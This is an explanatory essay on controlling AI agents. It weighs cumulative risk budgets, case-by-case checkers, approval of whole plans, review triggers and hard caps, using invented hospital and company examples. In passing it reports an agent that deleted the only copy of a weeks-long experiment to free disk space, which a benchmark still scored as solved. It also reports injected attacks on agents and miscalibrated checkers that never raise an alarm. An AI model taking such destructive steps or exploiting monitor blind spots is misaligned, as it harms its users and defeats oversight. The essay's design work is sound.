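The figures in this example and the next two are invented. Suppose a hospital's network fails, and the hospital lets an AI agent repair it with a total risk of making things worse of at most 1%. The agent restarts 18 switches at a risk of 0.05% each, which brings the total to 0.9%. The next step is to restart the central router, which has a 95% chance of reconnecting the laboratory to the emergency department. Without that connection, staff will carry test results by hand for the four hours it takes an engineer to arrive. The restart also has a 0.2% chance of causing a fault that would take 50 hours to repair.

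expected hours saved = 0.95 × 4 = 3.8

expected hours lost = 0.002 × 50 = 0.1

The restart is clearly worthwhile, but it would bring the total risk to 1.1%, so the budget forbids it. Refusing does not undo the 0.9% risk already taken. If the agent had started with the router, the same budget would have allowed that step and left enough for 16 of the switches.

Past steps could still be evidence of how risky the next one is. If the agent had just made a mistake with a switch, the restart might be 11 times as risky, going by the lower of Rahman and colleagues' figures. The expected loss would then be 1.1 hours, still well below the 3.8 hours saved, so a checker weighing this step would approve it with or without the earlier mistake.

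*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) also found this problem in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents that shared a $250,000 limit on unrecoverable losses. A sudden rise in prices made all the agents try to buy at once, which used up the budget, and ordinary purchases then had to wait until the next period. When a human authority could grant a limited number of exceptions, 93% of the later purchases went through, but exposure rose by $75,000.

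An exception would save the hospital too, if someone were available to grant it. But that person would have to weigh the benefit of the restart against its risk, which amounts to per-action approval. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) accepts that a budget prevents overspending but doesn't guarantee a useful result, so it directs the agent to save a recoverable draft or checkpoint once costs become significant. That would leave the hospital's network in a known state, but the laboratory would still be cut off.

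### A checker that is wrong every time

Now suppose a company's agent proposes 10,000 similar actions. Each brings a benefit of $50 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage, so its expected harm is $100. The checker believes the risk is only 1 in 100,000.

| | Checker's view | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per action | $50 | $50 |
| Expected harm per action | $10 | $100 |
| Net result per action | gain of $40 | loss of $50 |
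| Net result of 10,000 actions | gain of $400,000 | loss of $500,000 |

The checker approves everything, and every approval makes the company worse off on average. The proof that a series of justified scans does more good than harm does not apply here, because it assumes the estimates for approved actions are right on average.

The company could add a budget that limits the total risk to 1%. If it uses the checker's own estimates to count each action's risk, the budget allows 1,000 actions. Their true combined risk is 1,000 × 1 in 10,000, or 10%, which is ten times the limit. The budget eventually stops the agent and reduces the expected loss to $50,000, but the company's records show that it stayed within the limit.

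A cap on the number of actions doesn't rely on the estimate, as long as the cap comes from a separate source. If the company allows 200 actions because an auditor can read that many in a day, the expected loss is only $10,000. If it derived the cap from the checker's figure of 1 in 100,000, it would allow 1,000 actions and have the same expected loss as before.

In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, bad estimates made a working budget either too loose or too strict. When the system charged half the correct price for each purchase, losses exceeded the company's limit in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the accounts. When it charged four times the correct price, agents completed only 5% of the proposed business by value. Managers would notice overcharging quickly because work would stop, but they might not notice undercharging until the money was gone.

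Counting actions is also crude protection. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract both count as one action, though they expose the company to very different losses. A permanent stop at 200 actions gives up 9,800 actions worth $40 each, or $392,000, if the checker in the example is right, and avoids a loss of $490,000 if it is wrong. The company should therefore prefer a permanent stop only if it thinks there is at least a 44% chance that the checker is wrong in this way.

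A much smaller chance that the checker is faulty is enough to justify a pause for review. If that chance is 10%, a review that was certain to find the fault would avoid an expected loss of $490,000 one time in ten, so it would be worth up to $49,000.

The reviewer has to test the risk estimates, perhaps by looking for near misses or by having someone else assess a sample of the approved actions. Waiting for something to go wrong is not enough, because even at the true risk, there is a 98% chance that 200 actions will cause no harm.

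### A loss that nobody can reverse

In the last example, the checker is accurate. An agent maintains the only copy of a company's customer records. Each action saves $20 and has a 1 in a million chance of destroying the records, which would ruin the $10 million company. Each action therefore has an expected harm of $10 and an expected net gain of $10. At 100,000 actions a year, the chance of ruin is 9.5% in the first year and 63% within ten years.

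One problem with the calculation is that it leaves out the savings lost when the company closes. If the records disappear in March, there are no savings in April. A careful checker would count the lost savings as part of the harm. If they came to another $10 million, each action's expected harm would double to $20 and cancel its benefit.

Even if the expected gain remained positive, the owner might reasonably refuse. An insurer that covered thousands of such companies could pay for the ruined ones out of the gains from the others, but the owner of a single company cannot offset its ruin this way. Customers would also lose records they need, although the savings went to the company.

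*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that averages hide rare but severe losses. Before each action, its system samples possible outcomes, gives the worst ones the most weight and checks whether the result fits within a budget shared by the whole task. In tests with one model, Llama3-70B, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 45.5% without a defence. The agent did its ordinary work no worse. This is a large improvement, but it would not protect the company's records, because even 100 sampled outcomes would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including an event as rare as this one.

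A conventional budget helps only for a while. An allowance of 1% risk a year would permit 10,000 actions, but if the company renewed it every year, the chance of ruin would reach 9.5% within ten years. A backup that the agent cannot touch would be better, because losing the records would then be an inconvenience rather than fatal. If a backup is impossible, the company can remove the agent's power to delete the records.

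Some systems already work this way. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design that lets agents managing computer infrastructure read live systems freely, requires approval for changes and forbids deletions. Anthropic's checker is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to send them has to run the command herself or leave the automatic mode. Chen puts commitments to third parties in the strictest class because undoing one without the other party's agreement "cannot be priced at any budget".

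Such rules matter because a destructive step can look sensible when the agent takes it. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks, but the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

### Arbitrary caps and missing alarms

Critics of budgets can argue that any total is arbitrary and that people and agents will adapt to it badly. A team may hoard its allowance and leave useful work undone, or rush to spend what remains before it expires. An attacker can use up a shared budget so that nobody else can act. Better rules reduce these problems. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, one misbehaving group of agents cut an innocent group's completed work to 48%, but giving each group its own portion raised that to 89%. The size of the budget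 is still a guess. Doubling it let more purchases through during the burst, but losses exceeded the company's limit in up to a third of runs.

Critics of pure approval can answer that it has no way to detect its own errors. In the example of the faulty checker, every record is marked "approved", and no entry looks unusual as the expected losses grow. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's fifty agents show a related failure. Each purchase was below a cap of $50,000, and local checks approved them all, but total losses exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents and the same limit, the factor was 48.

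The purchasing result is weaker evidence against case-by-case approval than it seems, because the local checks did not account for what the other agents had bought. A checker with that information could have seen that the next purchase would take the company past what it could afford to lose and refused it on its merits, as a doctor might refuse another dose of doxorubicin. The checker would need a running total to do this, so the simulation is a good argument for keeping one, even for a company that judges every purchase separately.

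The argument about alarms is the more serious of the two objections, because people can grant exceptions to an arbitrary cap but cannot correct an error they don't know about. A checker cannot tell from its own estimates that they are wrong, and when serious harm is rare, people learn of the error from outcomes too late.

### Approved plans, review triggers and a few hard caps

The medical model suggests a middle course of approving a whole planned series of actions, using the running total to prompt a review, and keeping hard caps for harms that build up or cannot be undone. This combination is an inference from medicine, but developers and researchers have built or proposed each part.

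Approving a plan lets a person consider the order of the steps and the total risk while all of that risk can still be avoided. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ACE, a research system that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on a plan. Devin, a commercial coding agent, has the user approve the plan and later review the finished code separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans in advance and flagging irreversible actions among the tools operators can choose based on a task's length and stakes.

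People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to requests to approve single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of those requests. Some of the difference may be unrelated to safety, since a user may reject a plan because she wants a different feature, but users who reject plans this often are probably reading them.

If an agent learns something new and has to depart from its plan, the approval should lapse, as it does when radiology staff find that a patient needs a higher-dose scan than they approved. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each approval to the exact command and gives it an expiry time. A developer could specify which kinds of action the approval of a plan covers and require new approval for anything else.

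The running total can then serve as an alarm. Claude Code already returns to manual approval after the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes handing a problem to a person after repeated refusals, repeated failed repairs of the same component, or a change that doesn't improve the original fault. These counts are better warnings than a total of approved risk because they track signs that the agent is in trouble.

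They would not catch the faulty checker, however, which never refuses anything. To catch it, the company also needs a trigger based on the number of approved actions, such as the 200 in the example. If the alarm merely sends the next command to a tired user, she will probably approve it, judging by Anthropic's own test. The reviewer should instead look at the whole run and ask whether the estimates still seem right. She should not refuse the next step merely because the agent has already taken many.

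The closest published design to this combination is the framework for military agents in *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026). It gives each action an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. When the scores add up to a limit set by the commander, the agent pauses until a person authorises it to continue. Agents must also present their planned actions in advance, with the expected effect on the total. In a worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have an allowance of 5 each, but the group has only 25, so they cannot all use their full allowance. The scenario is not a test of the framework, and the scores could be as wrong as any other estimate.

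A hard cap is most useful where the total measures the harm itself. Totals of money at risk and personal data disclosed do this reasonably well, as does the total radiation dose to one patch of skin. Pandey and colleagues found that an agent's combined actions went beyond the user's consent in 22 of 60 live runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that considered how actions combined eliminated the problem.

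In the hospital, a technician who reviewed the plan could have moved the router to the front. Even if nobody had noticed the order, reaching 1% would have prompted a call to the on-call engineer, who could have approved the restart by phone. Such a review would add little for the programmer whose agent edits a draft she can restore in seconds. She might need only to ban the agent from deleting anything outside the project and to check its changes before keeping them.
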